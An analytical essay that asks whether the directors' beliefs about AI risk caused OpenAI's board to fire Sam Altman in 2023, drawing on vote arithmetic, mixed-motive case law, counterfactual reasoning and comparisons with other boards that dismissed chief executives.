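Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available, and its members were among the early funders of research on AI's long-term dangers. Toner and McCauley had both worked in it. The movement's reputation was very bad when the board fired Altman in November 2023, because two weeks earlier a jury had convicted its best-known donor, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

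At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer laid out the links that make people suspicious. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement and associated with Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who runs Anthropic with her brother Dario. Toner also published a paper that praised Anthropic. The board was discussing a merger with Anthropic the day after it fired Altman.

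These links show only that influence was possible, even though together they look like a plot. AI safety was a small field in which many people had worked together, funded one another or married, and the Amodeis had been senior staff at OpenAI. We would expect to find such links whether or not anyone acted on them, so the likelihood ratio is not far above 1.

In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi calls a competing account of the firing a false narrative, spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to anyone worried about AI. He says they often exploited effective altruism's bad press. Zvi sympathizes with worries about AI, so he is hardly neutral, and an explanation can be true even if the people repeating it have something to gain. Still, it is fair to ask what evidence they had beyond whom the directors knew.

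Loyalty to Anthropic does not explain Sutskever's vote against Altman, and the motion needed that vote to pass. He testified that he was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger because he "really did not want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic".

He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He recalled Anthropic's side expressing excitement about the idea on the call with the board. The board also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Toner testified that she thought this was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

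Something that happened after a decision can't have caused it, but it can be evidence of what people were already planning. Imagine that the hospital board dismisses its director on Friday and offers her job to a member's brother on Saturday. If the brother had resigned from his old job on Thursday, the board had a plan, and we should suspect that the false figures were a pretext. If the member called him on Saturday morning because the deputy director had just turned the job down, the offer is evidence only that the board was desperate.

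In OpenAI's case, the comparable evidence would be contact with Anthropic before the vote. Sutskever had heard speculation that Anthropic approached a director that November, but nothing definitive. The document that the four directors signed on November 16 named Murati as interim chief executive. That plan went wrong when Brockman quit, investors wanted Altman back, and Murati, according to Toner, did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Approaching Anthropic makes sense as an improvised response to these problems. If the directors had been preparing a merger for weeks, they would probably have already known about the practical obstacles that ended the talks.

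We can still learn something about the directors' values from the talks. Few boards would consider handing their company to a competitor the day after firing its chief executive. The directors who liked the idea evidently cared more about what happened to the technology than about OpenAI's independence, which fits with strong beliefs about AI risk. The movement may have helped form those beliefs or bring people who held them onto the board. If so, the outside ties are an earlier part of the same background cause, not a separate motive.

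### Why the board acted in November

Sutskever's admission that he waited for a favorable board is probably the most quoted evidence for a power struggle. His waiting explains why no vote took place in 2022. It explains the timing of the November 2023 firing less well, because the last of the three departures from the board came that summer and the four directors could have acted months earlier. The situation changed in the fall, when Sutskever spoke to the independent directors, they saw the screenshots, and the row over Toner broke out.

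The row gave them a reason to hurry. If Toner had left, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would have had a bare majority of the remaining five directors, just enough to remove Altman. If an ally of Altman's had then taken the empty seat, the three would have been one vote short on a board of six. A director who had already concluded that Altman should go could see that the chance might not last, which helps to explain why the process was so rushed and secretive.

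This arithmetic doesn't depend on why a board member wanted Altman gone. Someone who wanted slower development would have needed the same four votes, and faced the same deadline, as someone who wanted an honest chief executive or revenge. Suppose one member of the hospital board had always protected the director, and the others waited for him to retire before dismissing her. His retirement passes the but-for test, because she would have kept her job if he had stayed, but nobody would give it as the board's reason for dismissing her.

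## How can a vote by four directors with mixed motives have one cause?

Removing Altman took four votes on OpenAI's six-member board, and he and Brockman were certain to object. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley therefore each cast a pivotal vote, meaning the motion would have failed without it. Beliefs about AI risk could have caused the firing by deciding just one of these votes, and so could any other influence on a single director.

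### What the bylaws required

The bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general, give each director one vote. The directors could remove a fellow director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, and they did not have to meet or warn anyone first. The consent needed as many signatures as a removal would need votes at a meeting with every director present, which is four on a board of six.

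Removing an officer, such as the chief executive, required board action. At a meeting, a majority of the directors present could do it if more than half of all the directors attended. If only Altman's four critics had attended, three votes would have been enough, but all four had to be there for a quorum. A meeting also required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, including Altman, and Sutskever was anxious to keep him from finding out. The board could act without a meeting only if every director consented in writing.

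Field reports that on November 16 the four signed the document ending Altman's employment. Under these rules, four signatures out of six were not enough for that. But the four could have first removed Altman and Brockman as directors, which would have left them as the whole board and made their signatures unanimous. This sequence is a guess, but all of these routes required all four to cooperate.

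The 2017 bylaws capped the board at seven members, but it had nine in early 2023, so the directors had changed at least that rule. They seem to have kept majority voting. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a simple majority of the nonprofit board could fire the chief executive until October 2025. OpenAI then began to require two-thirds of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors. The change was supposed to make Altman harder to fire, but it would have made him easier to fire in 2023. The board had only three nonemployee directors then, and all of them wanted him gone. Two votes would have been enough, so none of the three would have been pivotal, and Sutskever would have had no vote.

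### When one director is enough

Suppose McCauley would have voted to keep Altman if she had thought AI was no more dangerous than other software, and the other three would have voted to remove him whatever they thought of AI. Without her belief that AI is more dangerous, the vote would have been tied three to three and Altman would have stayed. Her belief then passes the but-for test for the whole decision, even though the other three votes did not depend on beliefs about AI risk.

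Someone who says that risk beliefs made no difference therefore has to be right about all four directors. If the four judgments are independent, a person who is 90 percent sure about each director should be only about 66 percent sure about all four, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.66.

For a fuller example, let the chances that each director's vote depended on risk beliefs be 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything of the kind. If they are independent, the chance that no vote depended on risk beliefs is

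0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.31

and the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.31, or 69 percent. So it can be likely that the outcome depended on risk beliefs even though, for every director taken alone, it is likely that the vote did not.

Without independence, the answer could lie anywhere between 40 and 95 percent. It is lowest if the directors' cases overlap completely, so that whenever anyone's vote depended on risk beliefs, the vote of one particular director with a 0.4 did too. The others then add nothing to that director's 40 percent. It is highest if the cases never overlap, so that at most one director's vote depended on risk beliefs. The chances then simply add up:

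0.05 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.95

The OpenAI directors probably overlapped a good deal, because they saw the same screenshots and talked to the same executives. Say there is an even chance that the evidence against Altman was so strong that any director would have voted to remove him, and an even chance that it was borderline. If it was strong, no vote depended on risk beliefs. To keep each director's overall chance the same, the chances in the borderline case have to double, to 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The chance that at least one vote depended on risk beliefs is then

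0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.49

So the estimate drops from 69 percent to 49, although nothing has changed about any director taken alone.

A skeptic can fairly object that this reasoning would make almost anything a cause of the firing. Sutskever had a grievance about his reduced role. If he would otherwise have voted to keep Altman, that grievance caused the firing as much as McCauley's fear of AI did in the example. D'Angelo may have had a grievance too. According to *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, Brockman testified that he had supported removing D'Angelo from the board, or at least having him sit out some of its business. If D'Angelo knew and resented this, his resentment is another possible cause.

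When a motion needs every available vote, whatever leads any one supporter to vote for it is a but-for cause of its passing. But one director's motive is not necessarily the board's reason for acting.

### Can a board have a reason?

Suppose the hospital board also has six members. Two think the director has done nothing wrong. The other four each believe at least one of three charges against her, and everyone agrees that any one charge, if true, would justify dismissing her.

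| Member | Gave false figures | Overspent | Neglected the wards | Dismiss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| E | No | No | No | No |
| F | No | No | No | No |
| In favor | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The board dismisses the director by four votes to two. If it had voted on each charge instead, it would have cleared her of all three. The board's opinions are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent.

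In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied groups that have to decide several logically connected questions, as the hospital board does. They proved that no procedure can accept whatever consistent opinions each member holds, count the members equally, treat every question alike, and still always give the group a complete and consistent set of opinions.

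A group has to give up one of these things. The hospital board could vote on the charges and let the results decide the dismissal, but then the director keeps her job even though four of the six members want her gone. Or it could vote only on the dismissal, as boards usually do, but then it has no agreed reason. Pettit has argued that a group counts as an agent with reasons of its own only if it is willing to reason as a group, sometimes against what most of its members think. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, in his 1992 article *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, was more dismissive of treating a legislature as a single agent.

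OpenAI's board was less divided than the one in the table. Toner says all four directors concluded that they could not trust what Altman told them, and their joint announcement gave a single reason. So if a board can have a reason for its decision, this board's reason was that it had lost trust in Altman.

The directors may have agreed partly because the reason is so general, though. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes Toner's own list from Business Insider: Altman's honesty and candor, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes", and the concerns two of his managers had raised about how he managed. Another director could have accepted the whole list but cared mostly about a different item. All four might have voted to fire Altman because they couldn't trust him, even if no single incident would have persuaded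 more than two of them.

Such a table would not need a separate column for beliefs about AI risk, because those beliefs affect how serious a charge seems. So the board could have fired Altman for the one reason all four directors shared, even if it would have kept him had one of them been less afraid of AI.

### What the four directors believed about AI

Sutskever's worries about safety are the easiest to document. He and Leike led OpenAI's team on controlling extremely capable AI, and after leaving he founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. But these worries don't show that his vote depended on them. Sutskever worked with Altman daily and thought Altman had lied to him personally, so he might well have voted the same way at a company whose products raised no safety concerns.

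Toner was an AI policy researcher, and her paper that October compared the safety practices of AI companies. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of effective altruism's main projects, and she testified about the rising stakes. Neither worked at OpenAI, so they had less direct experience of Altman than Sutskever did and more reason to ask how much harm he could do if he was misleading them. Their votes are the most likely to have depended on beliefs about AI risk. In the numerical example, the two 0.4s fit them better than they fit Sutskever.

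D'Angelo is the hardest director to classify. He runs an ordinary technology company and stayed on the board when Altman returned, but his public record doesn't quite fit that of a director with weak beliefs about AI risk. If his beliefs were weak, his vote would suggest that Altman's conduct alone was enough reason to fire him.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk* lists D'Angelo among its signatories as a board member of OpenAI, so he took the risk seriously enough to endorse the statement publicly in that role. We can't infer much more from his signature, because Sutskever, Murati and Altman himself also signed. A worry that Altman shared with his accusers can't by itself explain why they wanted him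 gone.

D'Angelo expected AI to become very powerful. The slides in *Knowledge Sharing and AI* (D'Angelo, 2019) show a future in which AI and knowledge sharing improve each other until they reach a point labeled "Singularity". In August 2023 he posted that the creation of AGI would probably be history's most important event and that people alive today would see it. The next month he recommended an article about how a pause in AI research could backfire. He seems to have thought that the stakes were enormous but that a pause, the usual proposal for slowing down, was a mistake. These views are consistent, and it is common in Silicon Valley to hold both.

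D'Angelo's behavior after the firing also suggests he was less alarmed than some of his colleagues. Field reports that on the Sunday, Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", which presumably meant terms for Altman's return. But someone had to negotiate, and Sutskever recalled that none of the other directors, including D'Angelo, opposed merging with Anthropic.

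So D'Angelo was probably the least worried of the four, though still somewhat worried. If he saw much the same evidence as Toner and McCauley, his vote is some reason to think they would have voted to remove Altman even if they had been only as worried as he was. The reason is limited because he may have had motives they lacked. For example, his company, Quora, ran a chatbot app called Poe, so OpenAI was partly a competitor.

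His own vote affects the calculation much less than the attention it gets would suggest. Suppose the chance that his vote depended on risk beliefs is 0.1, as in the independent example, and new evidence shows that they had nothing to do with it. The chance that the outcome depended on risk beliefs then falls only from 69 percent to 66 percent. If similar evidence reduced the chance for Toner or McCauley from 0.4 to 0.1, the chance for the outcome would fall from 69 percent to 54 percent.

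### How courts deal with mixed motives

American courts often have to decide whether a forbidden motive caused a decision that also had lawful motives. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board had declined to rehire a teacher, Fred Doyle. The board said it did so because he had made obscene gestures at students and because he had told a radio station about the principal's memo on how teachers should dress. The courts treated what he told the station as protected speech.

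The Supreme Court held that Doyle first had to show that his protected speech was a "motivating factor" in the school board's decision. If he did, the board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. This second step is the same-decision test. The Court worried that without it, a teacher the board was about to drop for good reasons could save his job by saying something controversial first.

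On the same day, the Court decided *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.*, about a Chicago suburb that had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The justices observed that a public body with broad responsibilities rarely acts on one concern alone, so challengers did not have to prove that race was the only motive or even the main one. If they proved that it was a motivating factor, the village could try to show that it would have refused anyway. For evidence of motive, the Court suggested looking at the events leading up to the decision, departures from normal procedure, and what members said at the time. The challengers lost because they had not proved that race was a motivating factor.

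*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) explains that an event can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, both may have caused the crash. The Supreme Court applied the but-for test to the federal law against firing someone "because of" sex, so an employer cannot escape responsibility by naming another cause that also contributed. By the same logic, the directors' distrust of Altman does not rule out safety concerns as a cause of his firing. Safety concerns were also a cause if the directors would have kept him had they been less worried about AI.

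None of these cases governs the removal of a chief executive. *Mt. Healthy* and *Arlington Heights* apply constitutional limits to public bodies, and *Bostock* interprets a law against discrimination. No law forbids directors from firing someone out of fear of AI, and OpenAI's bylaws let them remove an officer without cause. The cases are still useful because judges have had to work out who must prove what when motives are mixed.

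### The same-decision test at OpenAI

Before applying the test to OpenAI, we have to specify the disputed motive. If it is an objection to a particular safety decision, the claim fails at the test's first step, because there is no good evidence that the directors were trying to stop or delay anything.

The claim is stronger if the motive is a general belief that AI is dangerous. McCauley's testimony about the stakes, the article she wrote with Toner, and Murati's text about Altman's "hand on agi" would probably be enough for the first step, at least for Toner and McCauley. Both also gave the oversight of safety protocols as part of their explanation, so it is hard to argue that their belief only made dishonesty seem worse and was not a motive in its own right.

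The board would then have to show that it would have fired Altman anyway. Much of its evidence has nothing to do with danger, including the launch of ChatGPT without notice to the board, Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund, the executives' complaints and the alleged maneuver against Toner. Any board might resent these things. But the directors had put up with some of them for a year or more, and other boards forgive successful chief executives a great deal.

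When the evidence is this evenly balanced, the burden of proof matters. In a civil case, the board would have to show that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without the directors' beliefs about risk. Since it needed all four votes, it would have to show this for the four directors together. The chance that any one director's vote didn't depend on those beliefs is the same in both examples. In the example where the votes are independent, the chance that none of them did is 31 percent, so the board would lose. That chance rises to 51 percent when the directors share the same evidence, and the board would narrowly win.

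Lower courts have disagreed about how many members of a board must share an improper motive before it counts as the board's motive, and some have looked for a majority. If the question is whether the motive changed the result, one member is enough when the result depended on that member's vote, as it did on each of the four votes here.

### Did motives pass through the memo?

The discussion so far applies if each director's motives affected only that director's own vote. But the independent directors relied on information from Sutskever and Murati, so the motives of those two could have influenced how the independent directors voted. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011).

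Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented the time he spent on reserve duty. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had broken its terms. The head of human resources, who had nothing against reservists, reviewed his file and fired him. Staub said the warning was based on a fabrication, but she did not discuss this with the supervisor who wrote it. Lawyers call this a "cat's paw" case, after a fable in which a monkey talks a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire.

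The Court held that the hospital could be liable under a law protecting members of the armed forces if a supervisor acted out of hostility to military service, intended the act to get Staub punished, and the act was a proximate cause of the firing. An investigation by the decision-maker does not automatically remove the effect of the bias, because she may still be relying on information from the biased supervisor. The Court did not decide whether an employer is liable when the biased person is a coworker rather than a supervisor. Sutskever and Murati were Altman's subordinates, so the case is only a loose analogy for OpenAI.

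Sutskever meets the condition about intent because he wanted Altman fired, and what he told the directors clearly affected them. The remaining question is whether he had a motive he kept out of the memo.

Sutskever may have had more than one motive. Two days after the firing, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues his best understanding of why it happened, and Internal Tech Emails has published the email. Scott wrote that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, partly because OpenAI's researchers and product teams were competing for staff and computing power, and the success of ChatGPT had favored the product teams. Scott was an outsider who had strong reasons to want Altman back, so his account is not neutral. If he was right, the quarrel was about resources, but it could also have been about safety if Sutskever wanted those resources to make AI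 safe.

If Sutskever's real motive was fear of what Altman would do with advanced AI, he could have filled the memo with examples of Altman's alleged lying and office politics because he expected them to persuade the other directors. The independent directors could then have voted purely over candor, and truthfully said so, even though Sutskever had chosen their evidence out of concern about safety. This possibility is hard to test because the memo would look the same if his real motive was wounded pride.

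The directors did little to protect themselves against it. They sensibly asked for screenshots, but Sutskever chose which ones to include, and he testified in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he "fully believed" what Murati told him. When the directors turned to Murati herself, they were largely checking her claims with the person who had made them.

The other directors had their own experiences of Altman, which limits how much of the vote any hidden motive of Sutskever's could explain. But Sutskever still influenced them, since they had not acted on those experiences before he came to them.

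However, tracing Sutskever's influence on the other directors through his memo is partly redundant, because he cast one of the four votes himself, whereas Staub's supervisors did not make the final decision. If he would not have voted for removal without his fear of AI, that fear was a but-for cause of the result, regardless of how the others interpreted his screenshots.

Murati had no vote, so her motives could have affected the outcome only through the memo and her conversations with the directors. It is unclear whether she intended Altman's removal. She had discussed it with Sutskever, but she testified that she wanted Altman to stay. Toner complained that Murati was "remarkably passive" after he was gone, and said she was waiting to see what would happen without realizing that her own actions would determine it.

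Her 2022 list of complaints mostly supports her testimony that her concerns were about management. In the complaint closest to the mission, she wrote that the company's top-cited goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how it got there. In the same document she complained that OpenAI was not in the habit of doing what its users wanted, which is a concern about running a product business. That makes it less likely that the revenue complaint was a worry about a nonprofit losing its way, though it could be read as one. She had signed the CAIS statement, so she shared the general worry about AI. That worry may have influenced what she chose to pass on, but nothing in her testimony or her 2022 complaints suggests that it did.

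## Would a board without safety concerns have acted?

People who disagree about whether safety concerns made the difference often ask whether another board would have fired Altman. They may be imagining any of these boards:

- The same four directors, with the same evidence and duties, but no more worried about AI than about other software.
- The same four directors, with all their worries, but owing their duty to OpenAI's investors instead of its mission.
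- Ordinary commercial directors who receive the same evidence about Altman.
- The same worried directors, with a chief executive they trust.

People who say the board fired Altman over candor, and that safety had nothing to do with it, usually imagine ordinary directors in the same position and expect that they would also have fired him. They may add that directors worried about safety would have kept a chief executive they trusted. People who say safety was crucial tend to imagine a board that answers to investors or doesn't fear AI, and they can't believe it would have fired the industry's most successful chief executive.

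Ordinary directors might have fired Altman even if the four directors who fired him would not have done so without their worries about AI.

### Changing as little history as possible

In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed rules for judging claims about what might have been. Under their minimal-rewrite rule, an imagined change should alter as few established facts as possible. If the imagined world differs from ours in ten ways, we can't tell which of them changed the outcome.

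Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, gives the US presidential election of 2000 as a good example. A few disputed ballots in Florida could have made Al Gore president without changing much else about the country, so it is sensible to ask whether he would have invaded Iraq. The political scientist Frank Harvey concluded that he probably would have, which suggests that replacing the people who decide doesn't always change the decision. It is much less useful to ask whether a democratic Soviet Union would have avoided the Cold War, because whatever made it democratic by 1945 would have changed too much else for anyone to trace the effects.

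By this standard, the easiest case to imagine is one in which the directors trusted Altman. He could have told them about the ChatGPT launch, the India test and his ownership of the Startup Fund, and dealt more openly with his executives and Toner. The directors would then almost certainly not have fired him that November, since they had kept him for years despite their worries about AI. If his lack of candor was a habit, as the directors believed, he would have had to change more than a few emails, but the change is still fairly small.

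So distrust passes the but-for test about as clearly as anything in this history can, but that doesn't make it more important than the directors' beliefs about AI. Levy warns against this inference with the example of a football player who drops a pass that might have won the game. We can easily imagine him catching it, but countless earlier plays also explain the score.

A board that answered to investors is the hardest to imagine. If OpenAI had become an ordinary company in 2019, investors would probably have had board seats, shareholders could have replaced the directors, and Toner and McCauley might never have joined. Altman might also have kept the board better informed if its members had controlled his funding, and then there would have been less evidence against him.

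Removing the four directors' beliefs about AI raises a similar problem, because a Toner who had never worried about AI would probably have had a different career. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, suggests a way around this by asking what he would have eaten for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If the oatmeal is missing because he didn't go shopping, there is probably no bread either. If his children ate it, he can have bread. To find out what difference the oatmeal itself makes, he imagines it gone and leaves everything else in the kitchen the same. He argues that such a change can reveal a cause even if it is far-fetched.

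We can do the same with the directors by supposing that they woke up on November 1, 2023, believing that advanced AI was about as dangerous as accounting software, with their duties, the screenshots and their memories of Altman unchanged. That could not happen, but we can still sensibly ask what they would have done. The question is hard to answer because, as Virmajoki concedes, a far-fetched change may leave us with no real cases to compare it with.

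Ordinary directors are easier to study because thousands of companies have them. A small change to OpenAI's own history would be to suppose that the board had replaced the members it lost in 2023 with businesspeople friendly to Altman. The four critics would still have had a majority on a board of seven if one such director had joined, but would have been one vote short if two had. This vote count doesn't show how a businessperson without ties to Altman would have judged the screenshots. The board had also deadlocked over adding an AI safety expert, so a board that readily gave the seats to businesspeople might already have cared less about safety.

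We also have to assume that the evidence would have reached ordinary directors. Sutskever took his worries to Toner, but he might not have taken them to, for example, a retired banker. Philosophers use the term "cotenability" for the requirement that such assumptions fit together.

The question also needs a date. Many people say that a 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku led the United States to escalate the Vietnam War. Levy quotes the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy's reply that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. If a less worried board had not fired Altman in November 2023, another incident might have led it to do so in 2024. The directors' beliefs about AI would then have affected only the timing of his firing.

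### A grocery chain that fired its chief executive twice

One of the closest comparisons is Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain with ninety stores, more than 30,000 employees and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. Its board fired the same successful chief executive in 2014 and again in 2025. A judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery recounts both dismissals in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026).

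Arthur T. Demoulas took over the family business in 2008. He ran the stores very well and saw little need for a board, telling the directors in 2012, "There's only one boss in the company." Two years later a relative switched sides in a family feud, which gave Demoulas's cousins a majority of the shares. They replaced two directors, and the new majority fired him for failing to give the board information, appear before it or meet its members when they asked. He later admitted in court that he had not given them the information.

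Employees walked out for weeks, customers boycotted the stores, and many suppliers stopped filling orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt. That August, Demoulas and his three sisters agreed to buy out the cousins for $1.6 billion, and he came back as chief executive. He says he had nothing to do with the revolt. Laster did not believe him, partly because Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether the store managers would lock the doors if the cousins fired him.

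The sisters now held about 61 percent of the shares, but they felt their brother shut them out of the company. Between 2019 and 2023 they put three outside directors on the five-member board. Demoulas would not give the first two his cell phone number, and told them he did not use email or text messages. The board still voted unanimously in April 2024 to give him a raise and a bonus. Afterward Steve Collins, one of the outside directors, wrote a sort of report card that gave Demoulas an A for running the business and a D for a group of subjects that included communication, succession and his treatment of the family.

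In August 2024 the directors handed him a list of what they wanted:

- regular budgets
- a vote on projects costing more than $10 million before he committed to them
- presentations from other executives
- no celebration of the 2014 walkout
- a successor who was not one of his children

He made no real progress on any of it. That November the directors learned about a new site in Maine minutes before the public did, much as Toner had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. In January he went around the room asking each of them whether they would fire him despite the company's strong results. Two said they would, depending on the circumstances.

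In the spring of 2025 the outside directors heard from two sources that Demoulas's lieutenants were preparing another walkout. They also learned that he had paid employees $15 million in bonuses without asking the board, to thank them for 2014. They formed a committee without his remaining ally on the board, because they expected that director to tip him off. In late May they suspended Demoulas with pay, along with his lieutenants, his brother-in-law and two of his children.

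A law firm then interviewed the directors and 24 current and former employees. It reported that his relationship with the board had broken down "irretrievably" and that he had probably orchestrated the plan for a walkout. The firm was also the directors' counsel, so it was not neutral. After mediation failed, the three directors fired him on September 9. The company has performed well since.

In court, Demoulas argued that the directors had acted in bad faith to help his sisters. Laster ruled against him in April 2026. He accepted that Demoulas was a good operator and that the directors had not removed him over problems with the business, but wrote that operating the business well is "not the only dimension of a CEO's job". He found that the directors could rationally conclude that Demoulas's resistance to oversight threatened the company. Laster did not decide whether firing him was the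 best choice, because Delaware judges generally defer to directors who act loyally, in good faith and with due care, and Demoulas could not prove bad faith.

The case shows that an ordinary board can remove a star chief executive for resisting oversight. These directors owed their duty to shareholders and had no unusual fears about what the company sold. Their main complaint was that the chief executive decided how much they got to know, which is close to the OpenAI directors' complaint. Delaware law, which governed them, doesn't limit the duty of candor to dangerous industries. Laster cites earlier Delaware rulings that directors have an "unremitting obligation" to be candid with one another. OpenAI's nonprofit is also a Delaware corporation, and Altman sat on its board.

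The Market Basket case is weaker evidence of how likely an ordinary board would have been to fire Altman. The Market Basket directors had the majority owners' support, whereas OpenAI's largest investor was Microsoft, whose chief executive openly backed Altman after the board fired him. The Market Basket directors were also dealing with a family quarrel over succession and the threat of a walkout. And the case is on record because it ended in a dismissal and a lawsuit, while boards that complain about a chief executive for years and then do nothing don't usually appear in court opinions.

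The Market Basket directors were also much slower than OpenAI's. They fired Demoulas more than six years after the first of them joined the board, and only after a written list, a suspension, an investigation and mediation. The OpenAI directors fired Altman the same fall they saw Sutskever's screenshots. The Market Basket directors might well have acted against Altman eventually, but they probably would not have fired him on November 17 without hearing his side. Market Basket's 2014 board moved faster, but control of it had just changed in the middle of a feud.

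### BP, McDonald's and Nestlé

Hurst (2023) reports that Bernard Looney, chief executive of the oil company BP, stepped down on September 12, 2023, two months before OpenAI's board fired Altman, because he had not fully disclosed his past relationships with colleagues. He had given BP's board assurances about those relationships in July 2022. BP announced when he left that he accepted he had not been "fully transparent", which is close to the OpenAI directors' phrase "consistently candid".

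BP's board went further in December, when it concluded that Looney had "knowingly misled the board" and dismissed him without notice, according to The Irish Times' *Former BP boss, Irishman Bernard Looney, to forfeit £32.4m after ‘serious misconduct’* (2023). *BP Focuses on Misleading Statements, Not Relationships* (2023) compares the two announcements and notes that the second was more about the deception than the relationships.

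So BP's directors treated misleading them as serious misconduct, although the subject put nobody in physical danger. But Looney had already resigned, and a finding of misconduct helped justify withholding up to £32.4 million from him, so the board had a financial reason to emphasize the deception. The subject may also have mattered, because a chief executive's relationships with colleagues can lead to lawsuits and unfair promotions. The directors might have overlooked a false assurance about something trivial.

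McDonald's board fired its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in 2019 over a relationship with an employee, although the share price had roughly doubled under him. The company later sued him for allegedly lying about other affairs, and he returned $105 million in cash and shares to settle (BusinessLIVE, *BP denies £32m payout to ex-CEO Bernard Looney over ‘serious misconduct’*, 2023). The case shows that an ordinary board will fire a successful chief executive for breaking a rule, but the alleged lying came up only after he had gone.

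Nestlé, the Swiss food company, fired Laurent Freixe in September 2025, a year after he became chief executive. It announced that an investigation had found an undisclosed romantic relationship with a direct subordinate, in breach of its code of conduct. Unlike BP's announcement, Nestlé's did not accuse him of misleading the board. Nestlé's shares had also fallen during his year in charge, so its directors were not firing a highly successful chief executive.

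All three boards could check a fairly simple fact, namely whether a relationship existed and whether the chief executive had disclosed it. The OpenAI directors instead had a collection of smaller incidents, and Altman could offer an innocent explanation for each, so even directors who would have fired Looney might have hesitated to fire Altman.

### How often boards fire successful chief executives

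Finance researchers have studied thousands of departures, which show how often ordinary boards act in a way that famous cases can't. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), Lucian Taylor estimated that large American companies fire about 2 percent of their chief executives each year. His model could match that rate only if boards behaved as if replacing a chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. He thought most of that figure reflected how entrenched chief executives are rather than a real cost to shareholders.

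Good results make a dismissal even less likely, including when they are partly due to luck. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), by Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan, examined 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. Boards were significantly more likely to fire their chief executive after the company's whole industry had done badly, which no chief executive controls. In 2023 OpenAI was leading a boom in AI, so an ordinary board would have been especially reluctant to fire Altman.

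But success does not completely protect a chief executive. Hazarika, Karpoff and Nahata, in *Internal Corporate Governance, CEO Turnover, and Earnings Management* (2012), studied companies that used accounting choices to make their earnings look higher or lower. The more aggressively a company did this, the more likely its board was to force out the chief executive, whether the company was doing well or badly. Boards tended to act before the practice led to a scandal. This is some evidence that ordinary directors punish misleading behavior even when business is good, although misleading accounts can lead to regulatory action and shareholder lawsuits, which withholding information from directors usually does not.

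Directors also rely heavily on impressions. *Monitoring Managers* (2013), by Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist, uses detailed records of what the boards of companies backed by private equity knew about their chief executives. "Soft" information, such as directors' judgments of a person's competence, influenced the boards' decisions much more than financial figures did. Sutskever's memo was soft information, so it was not a strange basis for a decision.

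Larcker and Tayan's *Scoundrels in the C-Suite* (2016) comes closest to addressing candor. It covers 38 episodes of chief executive misbehavior that the press reported widely. About a third involved lying to the board or shareholders about personal matters, and in 58 percent of all the episodes the chief executive eventually lost the job. But these boards already faced public embarrassment, whereas OpenAI's directors could have kept Altman without anyone outside noticing.

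None of these studies measured how often a board fires a very successful chief executive after privately losing trust in him. They suggest that the rate is low without evidence of dishonesty and higher with it, but they don't show how much higher. They also miss some firings, because boards often let a chief executive they want gone announce a retirement, and researchers then have to guess whether he was forced out. An ordinary board might have let Altman present his departure as voluntary too.

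### The board that kept Altman

One comparison is with OpenAI's next board, which judged the same chief executive. In March 2024, after receiving the law firm's findings, the board endorsed the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman and expressed full confidence in them. According to OpenAI, Taylor said "we have unanimously concluded" that they were the right leaders.

The company announced three more directors that day. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, lists Facebook, Procter & Gamble and Shopify among the boards they had served on. The new directors probably joined too late to affect the decision, which would have been up to Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

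This is the best evidence from OpenAI itself that directors with more conventional business backgrounds would have kept Altman. They chose him even though they knew more about his conduct than most boards learn about their chief executive's.

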